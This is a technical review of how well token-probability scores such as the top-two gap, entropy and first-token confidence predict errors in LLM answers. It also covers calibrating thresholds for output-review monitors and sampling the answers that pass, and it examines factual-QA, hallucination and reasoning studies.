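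Experiments confirm that thresholds set on older data often fail. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) calibrated thresholds on earlier parts of a dataset and tested them on later parts. Fixed conformal thresholds exceeded their risk target in 15 of 25 configurations, while thresholds that adapted as results came in exceeded it in only one. When tested on a different dataset, both kinds missed the target in 14 of 16 runs. The target was 10%, but the average risk on the new datasets was between 40% and 84%. At that level of risk, a monitor can meet the target only by passing almost no outputs, so the operator needs a better model or more reviewers rather than a better threshold.

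*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) used a harsher test that arranged the questions in an order meant to defeat the monitor. An ordinary fixed threshold exceeded its risk target in 14 of 16 such sequences, and conformal risk control did so in 4. Part of conformal risk control's better record comes from the 9 sequences in which it passed no answers.

Even without labelled answers, a jump in the share of flagged outputs after a model update, say from 10% to 18%, shows that the scores have shifted and the threshold needs checking. A steady share is weaker evidence that the threshold still works, because a model can become more confident and less accurate at the same time, which is detectable only with labelled answers.

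### Sampling the answers that pass

Reviewers who read only flagged answers learn how many flags are false alarms but not how many errors the monitor misses. To estimate misses, they also have to check a random sample of unflagged answers.

In the earlier example with a 5% error rate, 775 answers pass and 15 of them are wrong. A random sample of 100 passing answers would contain about two errors on average, and about one time in eight it would contain none. Finding none is therefore weak evidence that none exist. If the true error rate among passing answers is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent answers is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives an upper limit of about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. With no errors in 100 answers, the error rate could still be 3%, or 23 errors among the 775. The monitor that caught 35 errors would then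 have caught only 60% of the total.

Verifying a strict limit on the error rate takes a large sample. Lonkar calculates that showing an error rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 2,995 answers with no errors. This assumes the answers are independent. Invoices from one supplier, or a hundred replies to nearly the same question, provide much less evidence than the same number of independent answers.

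An operator can sample answers at different rates, for example by checking 20% of those just above the threshold, where errors are probably more common, and 2% of the rest. Each error found in the first group then counts as 5 errors in the estimate, and each in the second as 50, so the estimate stays correct as long as the sampling rates are known. Skipping the most confident answers entirely would be a mistake, since Qwen was wrong on more than a third of the English questions where its top probability exceeded 0.99.

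Setting the next threshold requires the same sample. Flagged answers all have gaps below the current threshold, so their labels cannot show how many more errors a higher threshold would catch.

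## Predicting errors in factual answers

Token scores predict errors in short factual answers moderately well. On longer texts they often do little better than guessing, and on some tasks wrong answers get higher confidence scores than right ones. Most of the experiments behind these results measured entropy or the probability of the written tokens. The most direct evidence on the gap comes from the medical exam study described earlier, in which the log gap and the top probability ranked answers almost equally well.

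### The first token of a short answer

If someone asks a model which month a library opened, the answer may be a single word, and its first token usually determines which month the model names. In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) tested how well the probability distribution for the first token predicts whether the answer is right. They gave three models factual questions with no documents to consult and told them to answer in as few words as possible, without explanations. The models always chose the most likely next token.

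To find the position, a program reads the answer from the start and skips whitespace, punctuation and literal prefixes such as "Answer:". The first token left is the first content token. (If nothing is left, the program uses the very first token.) It then takes the 100 most likely candidates at that position, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1 and computes

$$\varphi = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln 100}$$

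where $H$ is the entropy of the rescaled probabilities. This first-token confidence is 1 if a single token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely.

The scale has to cover a hundred-way tie, so ordinary doubt takes up only a small part of it. An exact tie between two tokens scores 0.85. The library example from the first section, with March at 0.47 and May at 0.43, scores 0.78, even though its top-two gap is only 0.04. First-token confidence and the top-two gap can also rank answers differently. If one token has 0.60 and four others have 0.10 each, first-token confidence is 0.73, which is lower than the two-way tie's score and so suggests more doubt. But the top-two gap is 0.50, compared with 0 for the tie, which suggests less doubt. Gabriel and Wang did not test the top-two gap.

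The questions came from two datasets, PopQA and TriviaQA, with 1,000 from each, and a fourth model checked the answers against reference answers. The main comparison was with repeated sampling. For each question, the model being tested wrote ten more answers at a temperature of 0.7, and a natural language inference model grouped them by meaning. Semantic agreement is the share of the ten that mean the same as the original answer. The table also shows stated confidence, a number from 0 to 100 that the model gives when asked how likely its answer is to be right.

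| Questions | Model | Share of answers right | AUROC, first-token confidence | AUROC, semantic agreement | AUROC, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.27 | 0.887 | 0.874 | 0.632 |
| PopQA | Mistral-7B | 0.25 | 0.842 | 0.775 | 0.701 |
| PopQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19 | 0.895 | 0.867 | 0.782 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64 | 0.794 | 0.778 | 0.614 |
| TriviaQA | Mistral-7B | 0.62 | 0.727 | 0.724 | 0.696 |
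| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.52 | 0.772 | 0.741 | 0.774 |

On average, first-token confidence scored 0.820, semantic agreement 0.793 and stated confidence 0.700. First-token confidence had a statistically clear lead over semantic agreement in only three of the six rows, so Gabriel and Wang describe the two as matching. But first-token confidence needs one answer instead of eleven and no second model. Grouping answers by meaning added very little here, since counting how many of the ten answers had the same wording as the original, after minor clean-up, gave an average of 0.791.

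The two signals overlap substantially, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.76. Combining them raised the AUROC by 0.021 on average and by at most 0.045, for Mistral on TriviaQA. These gains may be slightly overstated because the combination appears to have been fitted and tested on the same questions.

Part of first-token confidence's advantage over sampling may come from its continuous scale, which rarely produces ties. The share of ten sampled answers that agree can take only eleven values, so many right and wrong answers tie, and the AUROC counts each tie as half a success.

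Despite the high AUROCs on PopQA, the score wouldn't save a reviewer much work there. Between 73% and 81% of the answers were wrong, so even with a perfect ranking, a reviewer would have to check about three quarters of them to catch every error. TriviaQA is closer to the conditions in which a monitor is useful, but the score predicts errors less accurately there.

The choice of token position also causes problems. The rule doesn't skip articles, so for a band called "The Beatles" the first content token is probably "The", which hardly identifies the band. Two people with the same first name, or two towns whose names start with the same token, cause the same problem. A monitor that reads only the first token will miss uncertainty about the surname.

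Longer answers also tend to have lower confidence. Wrong answers tend to be longer, which explains most of this link on PopQA. On TriviaQA, a weak correlation of about −0.18 between length and confidence remained for Llama and Mistral after the researchers controlled for correctness.

The experiment does not show whether entropy is the best score to compute at this position. Gabriel and Wang tried only one number of candidates, 100, and did not compare their score with the probability of the whole answer. They also tested only English questions and three small open-weight models. Someone building a gap monitor could reasonably test the gap at the same position, which takes almost no extra computation once the log probabilities are available.

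### An older margin between whole answers

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023), the earlier paper that introduced semantic entropy, used a margin as a baseline on CoQA, a set of conversational factual questions. The margin had an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing.

That margin compares two complete answers found by beam search, a procedure that extends several candidate answers in parallel and keeps the most probable ones. The top two answers might be "March" and "In March", in which case the margin is narrow even though the model assigns nearly all its probability to the same month. The gap between the top two tokens has the same weakness at the first word, where the candidates are "March" and "In", but at the month itself it compares different months, such as March and May. The result mainly shows that near-ties between whole answers are often between two wordings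 of the same answer, so it is weak evidence about the top-two token gap.

### Long texts, supplied documents and invented subjects

A model can make more complex errors than getting a month wrong. It can write a biography in which half the claims are false, add a detail to a summary that the source doesn't contain, or describe something that doesn't exist. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) tested 46 uncertainty scores, not including the top-two gap, on four tasks that can produce errors like these.

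They used three models: Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B. The tasks were:

- RAGTruth, with 1,959 responses per model. The models summarized documents, answered questions from passages or turned data into text. Human annotators had marked every unsupported passage, and one mark made the whole response count as wrong.
- PreciseWikiQA, with 1,767 to 1,955 short answers per model to questions about Wikipedia articles, answered from memory.
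- LongWiki, with just under 2,000 long answers per model on Wikipedia subjects.
- NonExistentRefusal, with 2,000 questions per model about things that do not exist. The right response is to point this out.

A larger Llama model judged the responses in the last three tasks. The table gives the AUROC for some of the scores, averaged over the three models.

| Score | RAGTruth | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal |
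|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Perplexity (mean log probability) | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Summed log probability | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Disagreement among ten samples | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Number of tokens in the response | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

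Short answers are the only task on which all of these scores clearly beat guessing. Even there, mean token entropy reached only 0.63, though it reached 0.72 with Mistral. The results in the other columns give little support for averaging a token score over a whole response.

On RAGTruth, response length in tokens predicts errors better on average than any of the probability scores. The responses averaged 194 tokens, and longer ones have more room for unsupported statements. For Llama-2-13B, 27% of the shortest fifth of responses contained an unsupported statement, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. The sum's bias against long outputs is therefore useful here, and partly explains why the sum did so much better than the mean.

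When Agnimo and colleagues compared only responses of similar length, the sum still reached 0.64 to 0.75 with Mistral, so length does not fully explain the result for that model. With both Llama models, it fell to around 0.5 or below. How well the sum predicts errors can therefore vary by model, even on the same task.

RAGTruth's definition of an error also puts an average at a disadvantage, because a few unsupported tokens hardly change the mean of a long response. A true statement can also count as unsupported, and there is no reason to expect a model that learned it in training to be uncertain about it. Scoring shorter spans might help with the first problem (Lowest Span Confidence reached 0.59 on RAGTruth), but it can't help with the second.

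The LongWiki figures are harder to interpret because the labels don't depend only on false statements. The judge splits each answer into claims and checks them against Wikipedia. If $s$ of the $m$ claims have support, the quality score is

$$F = \frac{2s}{m + 32}$$

as long as $s$ is no more than 32, and an answer counts as wrong if $F$ is below 0.5. An answer with ten claims, all of them supported, gets 20/42 = 0.48 and counts as wrong. One with thirty claims, of which fourteen have no support, gets 32/62 = 0.52 and counts as right. No token score could be expected to predict these labels well, so an AUROC of 0.57 is weak evidence about whether entropy can find false claims in long texts.

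On the questions about nonexistent things, mean token entropy and perplexity were worse than guessing on average, though results differed widely between models. Entropy scored 0.56 with Mistral and 0.51 with the smaller Llama, so the average implies about 0.25 for the larger one, Llama-2-13B. In roughly three out of four pairs, that model was more certain when it accepted the false premise than when it refused. The wording of refusals may be the reason. An acceptable refusal can begin "I'm not aware of", "There is no" or "Could you clarify", so a correct response starts with a near-tie between possible first tokens. An invented description can follow a familiar pattern with little uncertainty. A gap monitor would probably also flag many of the refusals.

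Claim-conditioned probability did best of the scores in the table on this task, at 0.73. It discounts competition between words with the same meaning, which should help if the wording of refusals is the problem. But the version used here multiplies its values over the whole response, so it also depends on length, and token count alone reached 0.70.

A score's performance on one task was a poor guide to its performance on another. Agnimo and colleagues ranked all the scores on each task and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The average tau was between 0.09 and 0.13 for the same model on different tasks. For different models on the same task, it was 0.71 on LongWiki and 0.66 on PreciseWikiQA, but only 0.34 on RAGTruth and 0.30 on NonExistentRefusal. A company that picks a score because it worked on trivia therefore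 has almost no reason to expect it to be among the best for checking summaries.

These models are old and small, and were chosen because RAGTruth contains human labels for their responses. They were wrong on 86% to 93% of the short answers and 83% to 96% of the 2,000 questions about nonexistent things. Llama-2-7B refused only 72 of those questions, so its AUROCs on that task are based on few correct responses. Newer models may give different results.

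### The same prompts with newer models

Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared 16 detection methods on 17 datasets, but they also did not test the top-two gap. They had newer models write fresh responses, used GPT-4o mini to label each one as correct, hallucinated or an abstention, and excluded the abstentions.

The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B before the slash and Llama-3.2-3B after it. The first column is an average over eight question sets, which include multiple-choice questions, trivia and questions about supplied passages. XSum is a set of news summaries, and Belebele is a set of multiple-choice questions about passages in many languages. SelfCheckGPT tests whether other sampled responses contradict the first one. SAPLMA and MIND are classifiers that use the model's internal activations.

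| Score | Questions | RAGTruth | XSum | Belebele |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.76 / 0.71 | 0.71 / 0.62 | 0.64 / 0.58 | 0.69 / 0.79 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.63 / 0.66 | 0.51 / 0.60 | 0.52 / 0.56 | 0.65 / 0.76 |
| SelfCheckGPT, five samples | 0.74 / 0.70 | 0.71 / 0.61 | 0.64 / 0.70 | 0.66 / 0.75 |
| SAPLMA | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.78 / 0.70 | 0.67 / 0.57 | 0.68 / 0.68 |
| MIND | 0.78 / 0.78 | 0.65 / 0.63 | 0.62 / 0.59 | 0.73 / 0.75 |

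Perplexity again did better on questions than on summaries. On RAGTruth, it reached 0.71 and 0.62 in the test by Li and colleagues, but 0.44 in the test by Agnimo and colleagues and 0.47 in the test of Lowest Span Confidence. Li and colleagues used new responses from other models and had GPT-4o mini give one overall verdict per response, while the other two studies used RAGTruth's original responses and passages marked by people. An overall verdict may miss a small unsupported detail that an annotator would have marked.

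None of the more than 500 AUROCs in Li and colleagues' main results table is below 0.50, although several are so close to it that a few others should have fallen just below by chance. This pattern would be expected if the direction of each score had been chosen after seeing the results, so that an AUROC of 0.44 would appear as 0.56. Li and colleagues don't describe doing this in their account of the metric. If it did happen, the weakest scores look slightly better than they would in a monitor, whose designers must choose in advance whether a low or a high value triggers a flag.

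In the results for the two Qwen3 models, which are not in the table above, perplexity and an entropy score computed from several samples have exactly the same AUROC in five cases. Scores this different would very rarely agree to four digits, so a copying error seems likely, and the Llama results are safer to use.

The evidence is also mixed on whether repeated sampling is worth the extra computation. In the Llama results, semantic entropy did worse than perplexity in every column. In the tests by Agnimo and colleagues, it did slightly better than perplexity on short answers, and plain disagreement among the samples did better still. In *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), Ou, Liang and colleagues tested 21 methods with Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 models on trivia, school mathematics and code. Two scores for agreement between sampled answers, called Deg and EigV, did best overall. That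 ranking combines all three tasks and several measures of quality, so it doesn't show which method is best for trivia alone.

The studies disagree partly because they tested different scores. Gabriel and Wang compared sampling with the entropy of one well-chosen token, while the other comparisons mostly used averages over a whole response. The studies also used different sampling scores, and the gap between semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT on the questions shows how much that choice matters. An operator who already has the log probabilities can try a score computed from them first and add sampling only if it improves the ranking on labelled answers from the same task.

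### Confident errors

If a model assigns a probability of 0.98 to the wrong month, the gap between that token and the next most likely one is wide, so a monitor that flags narrow gaps misses the error. The model may have learned the wrong month from text that repeats a common mistake, but the gap doesn't show where the preference came from.

An AUROC doesn't reveal how many errors are of this kind. Suppose a share $h$ of the wrong answers have the same distribution of scores as the right ones, and all other wrong answers score lower than every right answer. A hidden error then ranks below a random right answer half the time, and the rest always do, so

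$$\text{AUROC} = (1-h) + \frac{h}{2} = 1 - \frac{h}{2}$$

An AUROC of 0.82, the average for first-token confidence, could therefore occur even if 36% of the errors had the same distribution of confidence scores as correct answers. At 0.73, the figure for Mistral on TriviaQA, the share could be 55%. Real scores don't divide so neatly into two groups, but the calculation shows that a respectable AUROC can leave a monitor unable to distinguish a large share of the errors from correct answers. Raising the threshold far enough to flag those errors would flag correct answers at the same rate.

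Such errors were common in the medical exam study, even among answers with a probability above 0.99. Gabriel and Wang likewise do not expect first-token confidence to detect falsehoods to which the model assigns a high probability. They recommend combining it with document retrieval, outside verification or human review where such errors matter.

Asking the model the same question again can fail to expose an error because the new answers come from the same probabilities. If the wrong month has a probability of 0.98, ten independent samples at a temperature of 1 will all give that month 82% of the time. The usual sampling settings make agreement even more likely. Gabriel and Wang sampled at a temperature of 0.7 with top-p at 0.95. If the software applies the temperature first, as is usual, these settings raise a wrong token with a probability of 0.90 and a single rival at 0.10 to about 0.96.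 Top-p then removes the rival because the wrong token alone exceeds 0.95, so all ten answers begin with the same wrong token.

In that case the gap is more informative than the samples. All ten answers agree, but the gap is 0.80 instead of nearly 1, so the doubt is still visible in the original probabilities.

A disagreement score can't recover information that the samples don't contain. In the version that Agnimo and colleagues used, Deg is the average dissimilarity over all pairs of sampled answers, counting each answer's pair with itself. If seven of ten answers are "March" and three are "May", and two answers have a similarity of 1 if they name the same month and 0 otherwise, the score is

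$$1 - \frac{7^2 + 3^2}{10^2} = 0.42$$

If all ten are "March", the score is 0, whether the library opened in March or in October.

Sampling helps with errors that the first token hides. The model may give a high probability to one first name for a person but split the probability among several surnames, and ten complete answers would reveal that. Sampling can also show that a near-tie was only between two wordings of the same answer. It can't detect a false answer that the model gives consistently. Catching that kind of error requires an outside source, such as a document, a database or a person who knows the subject.

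A summary can be checked against its source document, which is already at hand. In a comparison by Agnimo and colleagues, AlignScore, a model trained to judge whether one text supports another, scored 0.71 on RAGTruth. That was far above mean token entropy at 0.52 but only slightly above the number of tokens at 0.69. Automatic comparison with a source text therefore isn't guaranteed to find errors either, but it does use the right kind of evidence.

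### What the activations add

A model's internal activations might contain signs of an error that don't appear in its output probabilities. In the OpenHalDet results, SAPLMA raised the AUROC on the eight question sets from 0.76 to 0.81 for the larger Llama and from 0.71 to 0.76 for the smaller one. On RAGTruth, the gains over perplexity were 0.07 and 0.08.

On the multiple-choice questions in Belebele, the probes showed little or no gain over perplexity. With the larger Llama, SAPLMA scored 0.68 and MIND 0.73, compared with 0.69 for perplexity. With the smaller one, perplexity scored higher than both, at 0.79. The answer in this format can be a single option letter, so the next-token distribution already includes the competing options, which leaves less for a probe to add. A longer answer spreads the evidence over many tokens, and perplexity may lose much of it by averaging.

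SAPLMA's gains on other tasks depend on labelled data, because it is a supervised classifier that learns from answers already marked right or wrong. For every dataset, Li and colleagues used 60% of the responses for training and tested on part of the rest, so the probes had been trained on the same kind of question. Perplexity needs no training. An operator with enough labelled answers to train a probe could also use them to fit a combination of token scores, and comparing SAPLMA with that combination would be fairer than comparing it with a single average.

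Methods that read activations do not always score higher than methods that use only probabilities. With Llama-3.2-3B, they averaged 0.659 over all tasks, while the probability-only methods averaged 0.665. Among the methods that read activations, MIND averaged 0.75 and CCS averaged 0.57.

The benchmark doesn't separate errors by the model's confidence, so none of these figures shows how many confident errors a probe would catch. A probe could gain its 0.05 by ranking the uncertain answers better and still miss every confident mistake. The probe results in *Confidently Wrong*, the study of financial questions, are more encouraging. An operator can test whether they hold elsewhere by measuring the probe's AUROC only on answers, right and wrong, with a gap above, say, 0.95.

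## Predicting errors in multi-step reasoning and code

When a model solves a problem in steps, one early error can make the final answer wrong even if every later step follows from it. The model may then write its last line with a wide gap at every token. A monitor can score the whole trace, or selected parts of it, rather than only the last line. These scores pick out hard questions fairly well, but they are much worse at separating right from wrong answers to the same question. Two of the studies below, one on arithmetic and one on Java programs, report results for the top-two gap by itself, and it was a weak predictor of errors in both.

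### Early commitment and lasting uncertainty

Thoria and colleagues wanted to know which part of a trace best predicts a wrong final answer. They tested models ranging from Qwen3.5-2B to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH-500), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) and programming (LiveCodeBench). The main analysis uses one response per question and has four steps:

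1. Take the first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens of each trace, and also the full trace.
2. Compute five scores at every token in that window: the top-two gap and the four others described earlier.
3. Take the mean and the maximum of each score, which gives ten numbers per window.
4. Train a logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted inputs, to predict from these numbers whether the final answer is wrong, and test it on questions left out of the training.

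The classifier combines all ten numbers, so the results don't show how much the gap contributes. One of the two gap features, the maximum gap, is probably useless because it picks out the most certain token in a window, and almost every trace contains a token with a gap close to 1. The minimum gap would have been the proper counterpart to the maximum entropy, which picks out the most uncertain token.

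The results cover 23 settings, most of them a pairing of one model with one dataset. In 14 settings, an early window predicted failure better than the full trace. The paper calls this pattern committed failure, on the theory that the model settles on a wrong path early and later tokens add only noise. In the other 9, the full trace predicted failure best or nearly best, presumably because the model stayed unsure throughout. The paper calls this pattern persistent uncertainty. The table gives areas under the precision-recall curve for some of the settings. These areas are comparable only within a row because the share of wrong answers differs between settings.

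| Setting | Best early window | Area, early window | Area, full trace | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B, LiveCodeBench | 256 tokens | 0.430 | 0.374 | committed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MATH-500 | 256 | 0.186 | 0.126 | committed |
| Qwen3.5-2B, GPQA | 512 | 0.521 | 0.438 | committed |
| GPT-4o, GPQA | 1,024 | 0.640 | 0.635 | committed |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 2,048 | 0.816 | 0.821 | persistent |
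| GPT-OSS-20B, GPQA | 2,048 | 0.469 | 0.517 | persistent |

The early window's average gain over the full trace is 0.013 when pooled across the 14 committed settings, with a 95% interval from 0.005 to 0.020. This small gain is probably an overestimate. A setting counted as committed only if its early window beat the full trace, so the pooled gain had to be positive. The early result is also the best of up to six windows, and the best of six noisy results will often beat a single result by luck. For the same reasons, it is unsurprising that the difference was positive in all 14 settings, which the paper presents as a statistical test of its theory.

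The line between the two patterns is thin as well. Qwen3.5-122B on LiveCodeBench did best with the first 128 tokens, at 0.607 against 0.592 for the full trace, but the paper classes it as persistent. Gemma4-31B on MATH-500 showed no gain over the whole dataset, so the researchers split it by difficulty into four settings, three of which then counted as committed. (Treating it as one setting hardly changes the pooled gain, which becomes 0.012.)

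Another, simpler explanation for why more tokens can hurt is that half of the features are averages, so an informative stretch at the start counts for less as the window grows. A classifier that received the early and late averages separately would keep the early information. The "commitment point", the paper's name for the best early window, could therefore be a side effect of averaging. The study doesn't check whether the model had made its mistake by then.

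The analysis left out some of the settings where the classifier did worst. Its AUROC was 0.43 with Qwen3.5-9B on MATH-500, where 14.6% of answers were wrong, and 0.40 with Llama-3.1-8B on GPQA, where 63.4% were wrong. Thoria and colleagues restrict their theory to moderate failure rates, roughly 15% to 60%, because the estimates become unreliable outside that range. But many operators would not deploy a model that is wrong more than 15% of the time, so the theory may not cover the systems they monitor.

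The researchers also compared the token scores with agreement among repeated answers. Three models each answered the GPQA questions 15 times, and the share of matching answers served as the confidence score. The area under the precision-recall curve was about 0.78 for this agreement score and about 0.42 for the token scores from a single response. Guessing would give about 0.22 for Gemma, which got 43 of the 198 questions wrong. Adding the token scores to the agreement score raised the area by 0.026 to 0.045, but with so few questions, each of these gains could be due to chance.

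Checking agreement between repeated samples takes 15 times as much computation, so token scores may be more useful for deciding which questions need that check. Gemma failed on 20 of 196 questions even with repeated sampling. Skipping the check on the 30% of questions where its first response looked most confident would have missed none of these failures, and skipping half would have missed 3. For Qwen3.5-9B, which failed on 24 of 193 questions, skipping 30% would have missed 2 and skipping half would have missed 4.

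This worked only after the researchers removed any text the model wrote after its final answer. With that text included, skipping the most confident 20% would have missed 7 of Gemma's 20 failures, compared with about 4 for a random 20%. A monitor should therefore stop scoring at the final answer.

### Hard questions and wrong answers

A score can predict errors simply by tracking question difficulty. To test for this, Zhou and colleagues had five models each generate about 512 responses to each of 258 questions. The questions came from two years of AIME, a mathematics competition, and from GPQA Diamond. Each response's score was the average over all its tokens.

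Having many responses per question made it possible to measure two abilities separately. The within-question AUROC is the chance that a right response scores higher than a wrong response to the same question. For two questions that the model gets right at different rates, the cross-question index is the chance that the easier one has the higher average score. Random scores would give 0.5 on both measures.

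| Score | Right or wrong, same question | Easy or hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Logit gap, 1st to 20th token | 0.615 | 0.740 |
| Self-certainty | 0.615 | 0.733 |
| Negative entropy | 0.532 | 0.664 |
| Log of top probability | 0.528 | 0.659 |

For every model, all four scores were better at predicting how difficult a question was than at distinguishing right from wrong responses to the same question. With GPT-OSS-20B, the logit gap reached 0.668 for question difficulty but only 0.529 for distinguishing responses.

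An ordinary AUROC hides this weakness because it pools responses to different questions. In an example from the paper, a model answers two questions ten times each. It gets the first right nine times, and all ten responses receive a score of 1. It gets the second right once, and all ten receive a score of 0. The pooled AUROC is 0.90, even though right and wrong responses to the same question have the same score.

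The pooled figure is a weighted average:

$$\text{pooled AUROC} = \frac{N_{\text{same}}A_{\text{same}} + N_{\text{diff}}A_{\text{diff}}}{N_{\text{same}} + N_{\text{diff}}}$$

Here $N_{\text{same}}$ is the number of pairs in which a right and a wrong response answer the same question, and $A_{\text{same}}$ is the share of them that the score ranks correctly, with ties counting half. The other two symbols are the same quantities for pairs from different questions. In the experiment, 99% of the pairs came from different questions. For the logit gap, $A_{\text{same}}$ was 0.583 and $A_{\text{diff}}$ was 0.801, and the pooled AUROC was 0.799, almost exactly the second figure. ($A_{\text{same}}$ is lower than the 0.615 in the table because it gives more weight to questions with more pairs.)

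A review monitor usually scores one answer to each of many different questions, so the pooled figure is a fairly good measure of its performance. It is sensible to send answers to hard questions to a person. But a monitor's AUROC could fall from 0.80 on a mixed test towards 0.6 in a service where all the questions are about equally hard. The monitor's score is also a poor way to choose between two answers to the same question, for example when the system has the model retry a flagged answer.

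Part of the difference between the two abilities comes from questions that a model always or never gets right. These raise the cross-question index but can't be included in the within-question AUROC, which needs both right and wrong responses to a question. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the 865 of 1,290 model-question combinations that had both, the cross-question index for the logit gap fell from 0.740 to 0.666. Its remaining lead over the within-question AUROC of 0.615 could be chance, but the lead was still clear for negative entropy and the top probability.

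The two kinds of information also appear in different parts of the trace. The ability to tell easy questions from hard ones rose quickly with the number of opening tokens and levelled off at around 1,000. Short openings were close to chance at telling right from wrong responses to the same question, and the last few hundred tokens did better than openings of the same length. The tokens of the final answer alone had the highest average within-question AUROC of any segment, at 0.633.

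These findings suggest another explanation for the early-window results of Thoria and colleagues. Their main analysis had one response per question, so their classifier always compared responses to different questions. A high score in the first 256 tokens may mean that the question is hard for the model, rather than that the model has already taken a wrong path. Testing the commitment theory would require comparing the early tokens of many right and wrong responses to the same question.

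Zhou and colleagues used both kinds of information in a voting system. It drew up to 256 responses to a question but stopped once 32 had a high enough logit gap over their first 1,000 tokens, so easy questions needed fewer responses. It gave more weight to votes from responses with a high logit gap over their last 500 tokens. The system generated 82% fewer tokens than a plain vote over 256 responses, and its accuracy was 79.5% rather than 78.7%. Most of the benefit came from recognizing easy questions early, which is the more promising use for a monitor.

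None of these figures is for the top-two gap. The main score compares the first and twentieth tokens, and a separate test of other ranks starts at the third. On that test's responses, the log gap to the third token had an average score of 0.614 within questions and 0.738 across them, and the gap to the eleventh reached 0.625 and 0.757. Lower-ranked tokens gave similar results to the eleventh. Since the third token did nearly as well as the twentieth, the second may too, at least for the log gap.

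The plain top-two gap may be a weaker signal than the logit gap. As in the medical exam study, the log gap can separate very confident choices whose top-two gaps are almost identical. The log of the top probability hardly separates these choices either, and it reached only 0.528 within questions. If the logit gap's advantage comes from differences among very confident tokens, the average top-two gap would lose most of that advantage.

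### Where the reasoning first goes wrong

A reviewer with a long trace would like to know which step to check. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the point where a solution first goes wrong and measured the entropy there, not the top-two gap. They used a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from two mathematics competitions, AMC and AIME. They split each trace at blank lines and had Gemini 3 Pro judge each segment as valid or invalid, and people checked its judgments. They defined the onset of an error as an invalid segment that directly follows a valid one.

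Average entropy was much higher where the error began than in the surrounding segments, and invalid segments had higher entropy than valid ones overall. In 43.5% of the traces, only one segment was invalid. The later segments followed plausibly from the mistake, so a monitor that checks only the end could miss it.

Over 85% of onsets fell in the first 30% of the trace. This is partly because wrong traces ran much longer than right ones, and the extra length after an error makes its relative position earlier. For example, an error at segment 20 is halfway through a solution that would normally take 40 segments, but a fifth of the way through if the model continues to segment 100. The first 30% of a long trace can also extend well past 2,048 tokens, the largest early window that Thoria and colleagues used.

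Even if entropy spikes at most error onsets, most spikes may occur elsewhere. If onsets are rare among the segments, even a fairly accurate rule will produce mostly false alarms. The study compares average entropies, so its results don't show how often a flag would be right. Near-ties between tokens are also likely at the start of a new paragraph, because a solution can continue in many acceptable ways.

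Zhu and colleagues built a trigger that partly accounts for this. It checks only the first token after a blank line and compares its entropy with a high quantile of the entropies earlier in the same trace. When the trigger fires, the model writes three short continuations and keeps the one with the lowest average entropy. The reason to retry at this point is that in more than 20% of the failed traces, at least one new continuation from the last valid segment led to the right answer. A gap monitor could use the same rule to choose which paragraph to show a reviewer, but that use would need its own test.

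### Planted errors in arithmetic

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* does test the average top-two gap by itself. Its problems are chains of two to four arithmetic steps. The program that writes the prompt sometimes plants an error in an earlier step, and the model then continues from the wrong number. For example, the prompt might contain 97 bottles when the first step should give 96. Other planted errors multiply the number by ten, use the wrong unit or confuse a percentage with its complement.

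The study separately tests whether a score can distinguish traces with a planted error from clean ones, and whether, among the traces with a planted error, it can identify those where the error turned a right answer into a wrong one. A small probe trained on the models' activations detected planted errors with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model variants. It did no better than guessing at identifying which errors had made the answer wrong, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53.

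The appendix gives results for the gap in three of the five variants, here alongside the average log probability of the written tokens:

| Model | Planted error, top-two gap | Planted error, log probability | Changed answer, top-two gap | Changed answer, log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.451 | 0.574 | 0.585 | 0.417 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.432 | 0.622 | 0.621 | 0.411 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking mode | 0.646 | 0.345 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

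According to the paper, both scores run in the same direction, so a value above 0.5 means that more uncertainty went with the error. This is hard to believe because text with narrow gaps usually has low log probabilities too, so the two scores should fall on the same side of 0.5. Except where a value is exactly 0.500, they always fall on opposite sides. The most likely explanation is that the gap was entered in the wrong direction. If so, its corrected values for the two Llama models are 0.549 and 0.568 for planted errors, and 0.415 and 0.379 for changed answers.

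Either way, every result for the gap is within 0.15 of chance. With the corrected direction, narrow gaps were slightly more common after a planted error. But the answers that the error changed had wider gaps than other answers, so a monitor that flagged narrow gaps would do worse than chance at finding them.

The three scores listed for the thinking variant, including peak entropy, all have a value of exactly 0.500 for changed answers. Three different scores would rarely match exactly, so the value may be a placeholder for a comparison with too few cases. That variant solved only 12.8% of the clean problems and 1.2% of those with a planted error.

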